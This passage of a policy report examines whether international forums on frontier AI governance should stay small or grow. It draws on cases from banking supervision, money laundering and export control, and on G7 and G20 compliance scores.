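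Bringing in the heaviest polluter leads states 2, 3 and 4 to cut more. They gain so much from its cuts that the proposer can ask more of them and still get their agreement. State 1 pollutes slightly more under the wider treaty, but total pollution falls by more than a third.

Some history supports Gilligan. GATT's early members included India, one of the world's most protectionist countries, and he finds no sign that the founders wanted to keep such states out. When the Montreal Protocol took effect in 1989, its members accounted for 82 per cent of world consumption of the main ozone-depleting chemicals, and the protocol did not require them all to consume the same amount. The European Union has deepened its cooperation while adding members, partly, Gilligan suggests, by letting governments recognise each other's rules instead of adopting identical ones.

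In the model, State 5 would prefer to stay outside and benefit from the others' restraint. Its welfare is −0.55 if the others go ahead without it and −0.74 if it joins. It joins only because the model doesn't allow a treaty to go ahead if any invited state refuses, which Gilligan acknowledges is a limitation. A state that declines a seat in an AI forum can't stop the others from making rules, so it may well choose to free-ride.

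Harm also adds up across states in the model, so reducing the heaviest polluter from 2 units to 1.34 helps. But a loose limit on the state that hosts the most dangerous AI developer may achieve nothing if it still permits the dangerous release.

The conflict returns wherever members need a single policy. Gilligan's example is the euro, since countries that share a currency must share a monetary policy. A common format for incident alerts is similar, because its value comes from everyone using it. Informal forums also tend to adopt one text for all their members, and in that case his model does produce a trade-off. Some proposals for a wider AI forum would assign different duties to different members. Without separate duties, a vague text may have the same effect less openly, as each government interprets it to suit itself.

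### When is a small group the better choice?

Koremenos and her colleagues offer three conjectures about membership. They call them conjectures because they had not formally derived them, although each rests on earlier work in game theory.

They expect governments to restrict membership when members have strong incentives to cheat, partly because punishing a cheater can also harm the other members. If three states cooperate and one breaks the agreement, the other two may have to suspend their own cooperation to punish it, so adding an unreliable third member can damage a relationship that was working. A small group has another advantage when it can keep the benefits to itself, because other states then have a reason to offer something in return for entry. A group can restrict access to advanced models in this way, but not protection from a global catastrophe, which also benefits states outside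 it.

Koremenos and colleagues also expect governments to restrict membership when they are unsure what a candidate wants. A demanding entry condition helps to screen candidates, because a state that intends to break the rules will find it too burdensome to meet. Applicants to the WTO must change their trade laws, and NATO requires political and military reforms. When entry is easy, Koremenos and colleagues argue, governments learn nothing about a state's intentions from its membership. By that standard, the G7 learned little from admitting Russia in 1998, because it had asked for no formal promise in return.

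Disputes over who gets what, however, can be easier to settle with more members. Two rivals who bargain alone may each refuse a deal that benefits the other slightly more. With more states involved, these relative gains matter less, and a government that does badly against one partner can do better against another. New members also bring more issues on which to trade concessions. Rich countries have often obtained environmental commitments from poorer ones by offering technology or help with development. But a longer agenda takes more time to negotiate, and any member can hold up the package to get more for itself.

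Frontier AI has all of these features. A company gains if its rivals delay a model for safety tests and it does not, and governments are unsure of each other's aims and disagree about access to chips and models. The conjectures therefore conflict on how large a single forum for all these problems should be. Koremenos and her colleagues accept that the conjectures need not be consistent, since each rests on its own assumptions. They are more useful when applied to separate tasks. A small group looks better for promises that members are tempted to break, and a large one for bargaining over access.

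A large membership should be easiest to sustain for technical standards, because nobody gains by cheating on a standard that works only if everyone uses it. Yet the network of AI safety institutes has only ten members, perhaps partly because some testing methods need to stay secret.

### Enlargement while power is shifting

These theories mostly compare one fixed group of states with another. In *Informal IGOs as Mediators of Power Shifts*, Vabulas and Snidal (2020) ask what governments do when the balance of power between them is changing. A rising state wants influence that matches its new strength, and established states want to keep the advantages that existing institutions give them. Neither side knows how far the shift will go, and they may disagree about whether the rising state wants modest changes or a different order.

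An informal forum suits this uncertainty because governments can change its membership as the balance shifts, and leaders who meet every year can judge one another's aims. Vabulas and Snidal describe three ways in which governments use such forums:

- Established powers coordinate among themselves to preserve their position, as in the G7.
- Rising powers create an alternative and use it to press publicly for a larger role, as in BRICS.
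- Both sides work together, with established powers sharing some influence in return for support, as in the G20.

They expect these strategies to appear in that order as a power shift progresses. AI has not followed this order. The G20's principles came before both the G7's code and the BRICS statement. This is weak evidence against the theory, because the theory concerns the overall distribution of power and not a single technology. But it suggests that agreeing on principles in a wide forum does not necessarily lead to joint work on detailed rules.

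The Loop's *Why the resurgence of power politics favours informal governance* distinguishes exclusive clubs, such as the G7 and BRICS, from forums that bring established and emerging powers together. Enlarging a club can therefore change its purpose. If the G7 admitted China, the current members would lose a place to coordinate their position towards China, and they would probably start meeting without China.

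Vabulas and Snidal's argument also conflicts with the advice to keep out states whose intentions are unclear. If a seat is easy to withdraw, members can admit a state to find out what it wants. This is reasonable when the worst outcome is a wasted summit, but much less so when members share confidential test results, which they cannot take back. A seat is also not always easy to withdraw, as the dispute over South Africa's place in the G20 shows.

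### Pressure to grow beyond the best size

The idea that a forum has a best size comes from the economic theory of clubs. A club provides something its members can share and it can deny to outsiders, such as a swimming pool. Each new member helps pay for the pool but also makes it more crowded, and the club should stop growing when the crowding outweighs the contribution. Even if governments knew the best size for a forum, they might not be able to keep to it.

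Anghel and Jones (2024), in *The enlargement of international organizations*, argue that some organisations can't stop growing at their best size. What they produce becomes more attractive to outsiders and harder to withhold from them, so the pressure to enlarge continues. The organisation then comes to resemble a shared fishery, where the problem is preventing too many users from exhausting a common resource. In *From Club to Commons* (2025), Anghel and Jones trace this change through the European Union's single market, currency, financial system and security. The EU responded by strengthening its members' self-discipline and having them monitor one another, and Anghel and Jones believe that any organisation in this position needs similar reforms.

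The argument fits some products of an AI forum better than others. Any number of states can copy a published code of conduct without making it less useful to others. But leaders' time is limited. Divided equally, a two-hour session gives seven leaders about 17 minutes each, 20 leaders six minutes, and 60 leaders two. Skilled model testers are also scarce, and confidential information loses value as more people hold it.

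Outsiders therefore have good reason to want to join the meetings where members share these things, but crowding would damage those meetings most.

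## What happened when financial and export-control forums enlarged?

Two forums that write rules for finance roughly doubled in size in 2009, so they are the closest thing to a test of these theories. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets standards for how much capital banks need to absorb losses. The Financial Stability Forum brought together finance ministries, central banks and regulators to look for threats to the whole financial system. Forums on money laundering and the spread of weapons grew more gradually. They also used other ways to get outsiders to follow their rules, such as public lists of offenders and the promise of membership.

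### Banking supervisors after the 2008 crisis

The central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a group of rich economies, founded the Basel Committee at the end of 1974, after the failure of a West German bank disrupted markets abroad. The committee's decisions have no legal force, but it has a secretariat at the Bank for International Settlements in Basel. In 2001 it had members from 13 countries: ten in western Europe, plus Canada, Japan and the United States. But according to its own history, virtually every country with internationally active banks adopted its 1988 capital accord, now known as Basel I.

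The financial crisis made such a small membership hard to defend. In November 2008 the G20 finance ministers and central bank governors said the Financial Stability Forum must admit more emerging economies. The Forum's chairman, Mario Draghi, agreed within days, as The Global Treasurer's *Financial Stability Forum Chairman Supports the G20 Call* (2008) reports. G20 leaders also asked the main standard-setting bodies to review their membership. In March the Basel Committee (2009) invited Australia, Brazil, China, India, South Korea, Mexico and Russia. In June the Basel Committee (2009) invited the remaining G20 countries (Argentina, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey), along with Hong Kong and Singapore. This brought it to 27 members, and it announced no entry test. A trade-press article, *Basel Committee extends membership to G-20*, suggested that the Committee expanded partly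 to protect itself, because the G20 was giving more regulatory work to the Forum's successor.

The Financial Stability Forum, which the G7 finance ministers and central bank governors created in 1999 (Financial Stability Board, 2009), changed even more. In March 2009 it invited the eleven G20 countries that were not yet members, plus Spain and the European Commission (Financial Stability Forum, 2009). Counting the members given in *New members will boost surveillance, FSF says* gives 24 countries and territories plus the Commission, up from 12. The article also reports the hope that the new members would improve the flow of information about threats.

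Three weeks later the G20 turned the Forum into the Financial Stability Board, with a full-time secretary general, more staff, and a steering committee to guide its work between full meetings (Financial Stability Board, 2009). Larger economies and financial centres received more seats. Members had to commit to implementing international financial standards and undergoing peer review, neither of which the G20 requires of its own members. Koremenos and colleagues would expect a growing institution to add structure in this way, but the added structure makes the Board a poor guide to what happens when a forum doubles in size and still has no staff.

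### Did the new members slow the Basel Committee down?

The enlarged Committee worked quickly at first. It published the core of Basel III in December 2010, 18 months after its second round of invitations and 27 months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. Basel II, its main standard before the crisis, had taken five years, from a first proposal in June 1999 to a final text in June 2004. But the full Basel III package took longer than Basel II. The Committee did not finish it until December 2017, and revised the rules on market risk again in 2019.

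Even the fast start is hard to interpret, because the crisis both caused the enlargement and created the demand for new rules. The old 13 members might have agreed sooner. The Committee's earlier history suggests that size was not the main influence on its speed. Nearly the same countries needed only seven months to turn a consultation paper into Basel I, then five years for Basel II, which was far more complicated because it tried to match capital more closely to risk. Urgency may have sped up the first part of Basel III, and the work may have slowed as the urgency faded. But the dates would also fit if the new members held things up once the emergency was over.

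The larger membership did not weaken the text. Basel III required banks to hold more and better-quality capital, limited their total borrowing relative to that capital, and introduced a liquidity rule requiring them to have enough cash to survive 30 days of stress.

But most of the entrants had little reason to resist the strictest parts. Some of these apply only to banks large enough to endanger the world financial system. When the Committee assessed those rules in 2016, only China, the EU, Japan, Switzerland and the United States were home to such banks. Thirteen of the 14 entrants could therefore accept the rules with almost no effect on their own banks. Admitting states without frontier developers to an AI forum might be equally easy. Admitting a state whose companies would have to change their plans is a harder test, and China is the only Basel entrant that comes close to that case.

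### How old and new members carried out the Basel rules

Since 2012 the Committee has organised peer reviews of each member's banking regulations. It grades them compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant or non-compliant, although it has since softened the third grade to "partially non-compliant" (Basel Committee, 2025). The Basel Committee's *Implementation of Basel standards* (2020) gives every member's results. The table groups members by when they joined. The nine older members that were then in the EU count as one jurisdiction because they share a rulebook.

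| Rule | What it measures | Older members (5 jurisdictions) | 2009 entrants (14 jurisdictions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum capital | Graded compliant by 2016 | 3 | 12 |
| Cash for 30 days of stress | Graded compliant by 2017 | 4 | 12 |
| Stable long-term funding | Final rules in force by 2020 | 1 | 11 |
| Collateral for derivatives traded outside clearing houses | Final rules in force by 2020 | 5 | 6 |

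The entrants complied better with the capital rules, the central subject of the accords, than the countries that had founded the Committee. Twelve entrants were compliant, and Indonesia and South Korea were largely compliant. Among the older members, Canada, Japan and Switzerland were compliant, the United States was largely compliant, and the EU was one grade lower. Counting the EU as nine members would make the older group look much worse. But the entrants were well behind on the rules for derivatives collateral, so the comparison depends on which rule is used.

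These grades are more lenient than they look. Reviewers found more than 1,200 departures from the capital rules, and governments corrected most of them before the reviewers had finished. That is to the credit of peer review, but it means the final grades don't show how closely members would have followed the rules without it. The grades were also based on comparing legal texts, and a regulator with excellent rules may still be reluctant to enforce them against a national champion.

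It isn't obvious why the entrants scored so well. They may have wanted to prove that they deserved their seats. Simpler procedures may also have helped, because India's central bank can issue capital rules itself, while the EU's need approval from member governments and a parliament.

Both groups are late with the last part of Basel III, which was due to take effect in January 2023. By September 2025, the new credit-risk rules were in force in about 80 per cent of member jurisdictions and the market-risk rules in nearly 40 per cent, according to the Basel Committee (2025). India's market-risk rules will start in April 2027, as The Tribune's *RBI issues final Basel III market risk capital rules for banks* (2026) reports. Fitch expects Türkiye to begin applying the final standards in the same year, according to Trend's *Fitch reveals Basel III rollout progress in Türkiye, Georgia, Kazakhstan*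 (2026).

The United States, a founding member, has not finished either. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December 2026 that she expected final rules before the end of the year. The first American draft, in 2023, would have raised large banks' capital requirements by as much as 20 per cent. After heavy lobbying by the banks, the current version would cut them by about 5 per cent, according to Portfolio's *Lazít a Fed* (2026), a Hungarian report on her testimony. A powerful member can delay an informal rule for years and then soften it, however many other countries belong to the forum.

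Monitoring also depends on political relations. The Basel Committee's record of the standards Russia has adopted stops in September 2021, although Russia is still listed as a member. A country can keep its seat in such a forum even when the other members no longer know what it is doing.

### Money laundering: a small core and a large network

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) took a different approach. It makes most countries apply its standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, even though most have no vote in setting them.

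The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) at their 1989 Paris summit, together with the European Commission and eight other countries, according to LatestLaws, an Indian legal website. It has since grown from those 16 members to 38 jurisdictions and two regional organisations, according to the Institute for Financial Integrity, which trains compliance staff. FATF's list of members includes China, India, Brazil, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Russia, whose membership the others suspended in February 2023. FATF has a secretariat and, since 2019, a permanent mandate.

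An applicant to FATF must be "strategically important". U4, a Norwegian anti-corruption research centre, says this depends on the applicant's population, economic output and the development of its banks, or on whether it follows accepted financial standards. Under FATF's membership procedure, the applicant's ministers must then endorse FATF's recommendations in writing and agree to a full evaluation. Senior officials visit to check that the commitment is real, and existing members decide by consensus. FATF therefore tests an applicant's capability and then its conduct, which probably explains why it took over thirty years to reach two and a half times its original size.

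Other countries come under the standards through nine regional bodies, which help their members apply FATF's rules and assess how well they do so. The Financial Intelligence Authority (2025), Uganda's anti-money-laundering agency, describes the process from the perspective of an assessed country. A team of foreign experts visits to see whether the country's measures work in practice. A country with serious weaknesses enters a review, with a year of observation. If it doesn't improve enough, FATF's full membership may decide by consensus to put it on the "grey list", a public list of countries under closer monitoring.

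The list is effective because banks use it to judge how risky it is to deal with a country. A listing can therefore make foreign payments slower and more expensive, even for people who have never laundered money. FATF does not need to punish anyone itself, because thousands of banks act on its assessments to avoid trouble with their own regulators.

This also leads to the main complaint against it, that many governments have to apply rules they did not write. Transparency International's *The FATF process and low and middle income countries* lists the ways poorer countries can take part in setting the standards. A few are members. The rest can work through a regional body, attend as observers or respond to public consultations. The regional bodies attend FATF's plenary meetings as associate members, so non-members have a voice there, but they cannot block a standard or a listing. FATF reviews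 even countries that refuse to join a regional body.

The complaint describes the system accurately, but whether it justifies changing the system depends partly on the alternative. If every country that might be listed could veto listings, there would probably be no list. A milder reform would give outsiders a formal role in drafting the standards while leaving listing decisions to a smaller group.

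FATF kept writing demanding rules as it grew. In 2019 it adopted new standards on virtual assets such as Bitcoin and clarified what countries should do to prevent the financing of weapons of mass destruction. The UN Security Council also turned one of FATF's principles on terrorist financing into binding law that year, according to FATF's thirtieth-anniversary history. An organisation's own anniversary history is unlikely to dwell on its failures. The virtual-asset standards came ten years after Bitcoin's launch, but this record can't show whether a smaller FATF would have moved faster.

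### How India joined one export-control group and not another

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) and the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) are two of several informal groups through which governments coordinate export licences to stop the spread of weapons. The MTCR covers missiles and drones that can carry weapons of mass destruction. Neither group has its own secretariat, but France runs a contact point for the MTCR in Paris. *The export control regimes*, by Bauer and Maletta, describes the agreements as politically binding. Members decide by consensus and apply their decisions through national law.

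The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) and the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) each began with seven members. The G7 states founded the MTCR in 1987, and nuclear suppliers formed the NSG after India's 1974 nuclear test. By early 2016, the MTCR had 34 members and the NSG had 48.

India wanted to join both, and it changed its conduct long before either admitted it. It brought its export controls into line with the MTCR's through a 2005 joint statement with the United States, according to *India's Membership of the Missile Technology Control Regime*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo. It formally applied to the MTCR in 2015. On 2 June 2016 it announced that it had subscribed to the Hague Code of Conduct, a separate set of promises about ballistic missiles that it had helped to negotiate many years earlier but then declined to sign. Less than four weeks later it became the MTCR's 35th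 member, as The Diplomat's *India Finally Joins Missile Technology Control Regime* (2016) reported.

The timing is good evidence that the prospect of a seat changed what India did about the Hague Code. The change in 2005 is harder to attribute to that prospect, since the same statement promised India American help with civil nuclear power. Either way, the MTCR got most of what it wanted from India before admitting it. India had already accepted the controls, so its main gain from membership was a say in future decisions, including a veto.

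Other members' vetoes had already delayed India's entry to the Missile Technology Control Regime by a year. Italy blocked the application in October 2015, probably because of an unrelated dispute. Davenport's *India’s Bid to Join Missile Regime Fails* reports, from an official who was at the meeting, that the countries disagreed about the trial of two Italian marines, whom India had arrested from a cargo ship over a fatal shooting at sea in 2012. India's Supreme Court let the second marine go home in May 2016, and India joined the regime a month later. Under a consensus rule, an applicant may meet every technical condition and still have to settle an unrelated dispute with any member that raises one.

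By contrast, the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) did not reach consensus on India's application when it met in Seoul from 20 to 24 June 2016, despite intense American and Indian lobbying. The central difficulty, according to Kimball (2016) in *Nuclear Suppliers Divided on Indian Bid*, is that India has nuclear weapons and has never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. China was the most prominent opponent. India was willing to change its export rules to gain a seat but not to give up its weapons, so there were limits to how far the offer of entry could influence it.

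China was in the reverse position in the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). It had applied in 2004 and was still outside in 2016, according to the Centre for Land Warfare Studies (2016), an Indian military think tank. India's entry made China's admission harder, because India could now block it. The first rival to join a consensus body can therefore keep the other out.

These groups kept up their ordinary work with larger memberships. In 2016, the year the NSG failed to agree on admitting India, all four main export-control regimes updated their guidance on controlled goods and technologies. Officials may find it much easier to agree on adding a component to a control list, which is mostly a technical question, than on admitting a country, which is a political one. National authorities then license each member's exporters, and neither group publishes anything like the Basel Committee's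 grades to show how faithfully they do so.

### A hundred endorsers and the 21 that do the planning

In December 2002 a Spanish warship stopped a North Korean freighter, the *So San*, on its way to Yemen. Inspectors found fifteen Scud missiles under 40,000 bags of cement. But according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Proliferation Security Initiative*, the cargo was not illegal and Spain had no authority to seize it. The United States launched the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) the next year to better prepare governments to stop such shipments.

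PSI is very easy to join. A state endorses a short statement of principles, promising to help stop trafficking in weapons of mass destruction, share information and strengthen its own laws, and nobody votes on its admission. PSI has no secretariat or dedicated budget, and its founders called it "an activity not an organization", according to the Arms Control Association's *The Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) At a Glance*. The full membership doesn't meet regularly either, so PSI barely counts as a forum.

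The Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) grew quickly and then almost stopped. Eleven countries founded it in 2003, and 91 had joined by November 2008, when RAND published *Enhancement by Enlargement* (2008). Only 14 more joined over the next ten years, bringing the total to 105 plus the Holy See in June 2018. *Enhancement by Enlargement* focused less on the 91 than on five countries that had stayed out and whose participation would make PSI more effective, including China, India, Indonesia and Malaysia. Malaysia became the 103rd endorser in April 2014, according to a chronology by NTI, an American non-proliferation organisation. China and India did not endorse it. Both have large ports and industries that make relevant goods, so the number of other endorsers does not make up for their absence.

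For an initiative of this age, it is surprisingly unclear what the endorsers do. A group of 21 states, the Operational Experts Group, plans the exercises and coordinates the work. Participation by the others varies, according to *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)*, a report by the Congressional Research Service, which advises the American Congress. Supporters say that regular exercises, and agreements that let one country's navy board another's ships, have made governments readier to act. Critics argued early on that nobody could measure the effect or ensure that everyone took part.

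The Council on Foreign Relations credits PSI with a part in significant seizures. But governments had stopped suspicious ships together before PSI existed, and they often keep such operations secret, so it is hard to tell how many of these seizures would have happened without it. Endorsing PSI's principles also doesn't change a country's law, so a customs officer who had no power to open a container still has none. *The Proliferation Security Initiative*, a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, recommended that participants develop their national laws and reform the experts group, which suggests that many still had gaps in their laws.

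### The precedents compared

The sizes below count countries and territories unless the table says otherwise.

| Forum | Secretariat | How states got in | Size before and after | Speed and content | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basel Committee | Yes | Invitation, after G20 pressure | 13 → 27 (2009) | Core of Basel III in 18 months, the rest by 2017; stricter rules | Entrants matched or beat older members on capital; both groups late on the final rules |
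| Financial Stability Forum | Yes, larger after 2009 | Invitation, after G20 pressure | 12 → 24 plus the European Commission | Wider mandate; a steering committee guides the work | Members accept peer review |
| FATF | Yes | Written commitment, visit, evaluation, consensus | 16 members in 1989 → 40 now, including regional bodies | Still adopts new standards | Evaluations, plus public listing that affects banks |
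| MTCR | No | Alignment of controls, then consensus | 34 → 35 (India, 2016) | Still updates its control guidance | India aligned before entry; no published grades |
| NSG | No | Consensus | 48, India refused in 2016 | Still updates its control guidance | No published grades |
| PSI | No | Endorsement | 11 (2003) → 105 (2018) | Principles open to all; 21 states plan the work | Uneven and hard to measure |

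All of these forums could still act after they grew. But those that produced detailed rules had a secretariat, a slow and selective admission process, or both, and the one that admitted everybody left the planning to a fifth of its members. This somewhat supports starting small and adding members in stages, though the Basel Committee is an exception, having admitted 14 members in four months without an admission test. It may have coped because it had staff and because its members shared the profession of central banking and had been applying its rules for years.

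### What carries over to AI, and what does not

An AI forum could copy the practice of asking applicants to change their conduct before admitting them. The G7, for example, could ask an applicant to have its leading developers follow the Hiroshima code and let outside testers examine their models. India's case suggests that this works when the applicant values the seat and can accept the conditions. It also suggests that members should secure the important changes before admission, since an informal forum has little leverage over a state that already has a veto.

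Peer review is also worth copying, but it would need more precise standards to check against. A Basel reviewer can check whether a country's law contains the minimum ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets, which Basel I set at 8 per cent. The Hiroshima code calls for companies to test their systems, but a reviewer would have to decide how much testing is enough. Until the safety institutes agree on more precise methods, AI reviewers would find few clear deviations, far fewer than the 1,200 found in Basel reviews.

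Publicly listing a country might put much less pressure on it in AI than in finance. A grey-listed country suffers because its banks need foreign banks, which become more cautious about dealing with them. Cloud providers and chip makers could be similarly cautious with a listed country, which might matter to a Gulf state building data centres with foreign chips. It would matter less to a country that makes its own chips and models, particularly if its developers release open-weight models.

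The largest difference is in governments' power over the companies. A bank needs a licence, and supervisors can inspect its books and, as a last resort, close it. The officials on the Basel Committee have these powers, so they can do a lot to carry out the standards they agree on. Most governments require no licence to train or release a frontier model, and developers know far more about their models than any ministry does. A state that joins an AI forum therefore makes promises about companies it may have no legal power to direct. Even where regulators have that power, private firms can do a lot to change the rules, as happened with the American capital rules.

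The location of the companies also matters. Almost every large country has banks to supervise, so most of the Basel Committee's new members had something to regulate from the first day, but few emerging AI powers have a frontier developer. The others would be voting on rules for other countries' companies. Agreeing to those rules would place little burden on them, which gives the states with developers a reason to resist enlargement.

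Export controls are similarly limited, because they work best on things that a customs officer can find, such as a missile engine or a centrifuge part. Chips fit this description reasonably well, but a model's trained parameters are a file that someone can copy across a border in hours without passing through a port.

Forums can also move too slowly. The Basel Committee published the final part of Basel III in December 2017, six months before OpenAI released its first GPT model, and American banks were still waiting for the resulting rules in December 2026. An AI forum that worked at this pace would regulate models that no one uses any more. Export-control groups are a more useful example, because they keep their general guidelines and revise the lists of goods that the guidelines cover. An AI forum could likewise settle its principles among many members and let a smaller technical group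 update the tests and thresholds. The members would have to agree in advance not to reopen each update, which export-control groups have never done, since their lists still change only by consensus.

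## Do members of larger forums keep their promises?

Most G7 and G20 promises contain no number, so compliance is harder to check than it is for banking rules that set one. Two linked research groups at the University of Toronto have tried to measure it, starting with the G7 in 1996. Their long-run averages are 78 per cent for the G7 and 71 per cent for the G20, so members of the larger forum appear to do slightly worse. It is much less clear that the G20's size is the reason, or that a high percentage means governments did anything difficult.

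### How the Toronto groups score a promise

After each summit, researchers list every specific promise of future action in the leaders' texts and choose a few to follow. *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report* (Wu and Kaur, 2025) covers 13 of the 174 commitments that G20 leaders made in Rio. The selection has to reflect the range of the agenda and the host's priorities. Each promise chosen must also be measurable and possible to carry out at least partly within a year, which probably excludes some of the slower and harder ones.

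Analysts search official documents and news reports for what each member did, and give it one of three scores:

- +1 for full compliance
- 0 for partial compliance or work in progress
- −1 for no compliance, or for action against the promise

They average the scores and convert the average *S* into a percentage *P*:

*P* = 50 × (*S* + 1)

The Rio average was +0.40, which converts to 70 per cent (50 × 1.40). This is not the share of promises that members kept, because a forum whose members half-kept every promise would score 50 per cent.

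The method is open and the groups have applied it for many years, which makes it more useful than a government's report on itself. But it depends on public information, so a government that announces a lot may look better than one that works quietly. The analysts also have to judge how much action counts as keeping a promise. Van Nieuwstadt and Goheen (2026) call their *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* a living document whose scores may change, and say that volunteers produced it.

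### Full marks for discussing AI

At the New Delhi summit in 2023, G20 leaders promised to "promote international cooperation and further discussions on international governance for AI". A member scored +1 for doing both, 0 for promoting cooperation without furthering the discussions, and −1 for doing neither.

The *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Interim Compliance Report* (Raina and Batra, 2024) gave 18 members +1 and the other two, Argentina and Mexico, 0, for an average of +0.90, or 95 per cent. The *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (Raina and Batra, 2024) gave all twenty members +1, or 100 per cent.

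Such different governments all got full marks because the scoring guidelines defined "promote" to include supporting something that already existed, and a verbal reaffirmation could count as action. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI by consensus, and the analysts counted agreeing to it as promoting cooperation. By that standard, any UN member that joined the consensus would already have avoided a −1, whether or not it belonged to the G20.

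Argentina had to do little to move from 0 to +1. The interim report credited it with the UN resolution and listed a regional conference it had held on AI rules, but found no strong action on international governance. The final report added, among other things, a second UN resolution, a meeting of Latin American parliamentarians in Buenos Aires, and Argentina's entry into the Hiroshima Process Friends Group. None of this diplomatic activity required a developer to test a model differently or delay a release.

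The fault is mostly in the promise leaders made, because that promise is what the analysts scored. A commitment to hold discussions is easy to keep because governments were going to discuss AI anyway.

The G7's recent scores on AI have a similar weakness. In *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, Kirton (2026), who directs the G20 group, reports 91 per cent compliance with the digital, AI and quantum promises of the 2025 Kananaskis summit. Two of these promises mentioned AI by name, one to help small firms adopt it and the other to use it in energy systems. Both scored 88 per cent, and neither limited what developers could do.

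Promises that call for a specific product can be much harder to keep. At Kananaskis, G7 leaders promised to develop a roadmap for critical minerals markets with minimum standards. Compliance was 31 per cent, compared with 100 per cent for a promise of "taking actions that support biological diversity and restore nature". But vague wording doesn't guarantee a high score, as a promise to "foster a common understanding" of how governments repress critics abroad got 56 per cent.

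### Do G7 members keep their promises better?

Overall averages mix different subjects, so comparing one subject at a time is fairer. The G20 figures below come from Kirton's (2026) *G20@20 Review’s Recommendations and G20 Compliance*, which draws on 447 assessments. The G7 figures come from *G7 France*, a volume about the 2026 Evian summit.

| Subject | G7 | G20 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
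| Macroeconomic policy | 85% | 81% | 4 |
| Energy | 85% | 71% | 14 |
| Climate | 74% | 70% | 4 |
| Trade | 70% | 67% | 3 |
| Digital policy, including AI | 74% | 75% | −1 |
| All subjects | 78% | 71% | 7 |

The G7 is ahead on four of the five subjects, but by a wide margin only on energy. The digital figure is also doubtful, because *G7 France* gives 72 per cent as the lowest score for any summit and several scores above 90, which are hard to reconcile with an average of 74 over only 22 promises.

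The two records also cover different periods. The G7's starts decades before the first G20 leaders' summit in 2008, and its early scores were often poor. *G7 France* puts the G7's average on trade at 52 per cent up to 2003 and 78 per cent from 2004 to 2024. Using only the later period would widen the G7's lead on trade from 3 points to 11. Correcting for period can therefore make the G7's lead look larger, even though correcting for subject makes it look smaller.

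Scores also change a lot while membership stays the same. With the same seven states and the EU, the G7 scored 96 per cent on its 2023 promises, 92 per cent on those of 2024 and 80 per cent on those of 2025. That fall of 16 points is more than twice the long-run gap between the two forums. In the latest drop, Japan fell from 90 to 65 per cent, and Germany, France and Italy each fell by at least 15 points. The United States scored 75 per cent for 2024, according to the G7 Research Group, and 73 per cent for 2025, so it does not explain the drop.

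Another way to isolate the forum's effect is to compare the same governments in both forums. The table averages their scores at three recent summits, excluding the EU.

| Governments | G7 promises of June 2024 | G20 promises of November 2024 | G7 promises of June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven G7 states | 91% | 74% | 78% |
| The six without the United States | 93% | 82% | 79% |

The seven did worst in the G20, as the theory of large groups would suggest. But the six besides the United States did slightly better in the G20 than at the next G7 summit. The United States scored 27 per cent on the Rio promises, the lowest of any member. President Biden had agreed to those promises, but the Trump administration was in office for most of the period that the researchers assessed. The change of government may therefore explain more of the gap than the number of members does.

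Nobody appears to have published a study that separates the effect of a forum's size from the effects of a promise's subject, wording and period. The G20 provides little evidence because it has added only one member, the African Union. Compliance with the Rio promises, the first for which the union was scored, was 70 per cent, close to the usual 71, but one extra member is a very small test. A better test would compare compliance with the same promise, made in nearly the same words, in forums of different sizes at about the same time.

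Kirton analyses how G20 leaders word their promises and how many they make. Compliance tends to be higher on subjects with many commitments, such as macroeconomic policy, although some of these subjects score below average. Studies by his colleagues link better compliance to more binding language, ministerial meetings and short deadlines, depending on the subject. These are correlations, and governments may write firmer promises where they already intend to act.

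Few promises have these features. In *The G7 Evian Summit's Strong Performance*, Kirton (2026) counts 172 commitments, only eight of them with a precise deadline. Evian had no compliance scores by the end of July 2026, so he used such features to guess at future compliance.

### Are emerging members less reliable?

In the early years of the G20, emerging members did much worse than most G7 states. The historical scores in Wu and Kaur show the change since then:

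| Member | London, 2009 | Los Cabos, 2012 | Rio, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 30% | 69% | 77% |
| India | 30% | 75% | 69% |
| Brazil | 60% | 78% | 92% |
| Canada | 80% | 88% | 81% |
| France | 90% | 85% | 77% |
| Germany | 90% | 78% | 77% |

The spacing of the London scores implies that they cover only five promises, and the subjects differ from summit to summit, so individual scores mean little. Still, the 2009 gap had largely closed by 2024. New members may need time to learn how a forum works and to build the offices that carry out its decisions. They may also have gained more influence over the wording of the promises, which would make them easier to keep.

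The seven G7 states averaged 74 per cent compliance with the Rio promises, and the other twelve states averaged 67 per cent. But the second group includes Argentina and Russia, at 42 per cent each, and Australia, at 81. The five emerging AI powers in the G20 (China, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and South Korea) also averaged 74 per cent, ranging from 50 for Saudi Arabia to 92 for Brazil, the host. G7 membership is therefore a poor guide to whether a state will keep a general promise.

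An average can also hide a crucial failure by a single member. After the Johannesburg summit, the G20 Research Group suggested that other members could do more to compensate for an American government that did far less. Other members may be able to make up a shortfall in development aid, but not a broken promise to stop the release of dangerous models. If 20 of the G20's 21 members kept such a promise and the state with the most advanced developers broke it, the score would be 19 ÷ 21 = +0.90, or 95 per cent.

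### Does high compliance mean easy promises?

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, whose case for starting with a small group came up earlier, also wrote the best-known warning about compliance figures. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), they argued that states may obey international agreements because they mostly agree to things they would have done anyway. They were answering scholars who had noticed that states obey most agreements without much threat of punishment and concluded that enforcement matters little.

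The reasoning is that the more an agreement requires a government to change, the more that government usually gains by breaking it while others comply. Deeper agreements therefore need a stronger threat of punishment. Governments that can't provide one will tend to settle for shallow agreements, which nearly all of them will then keep.

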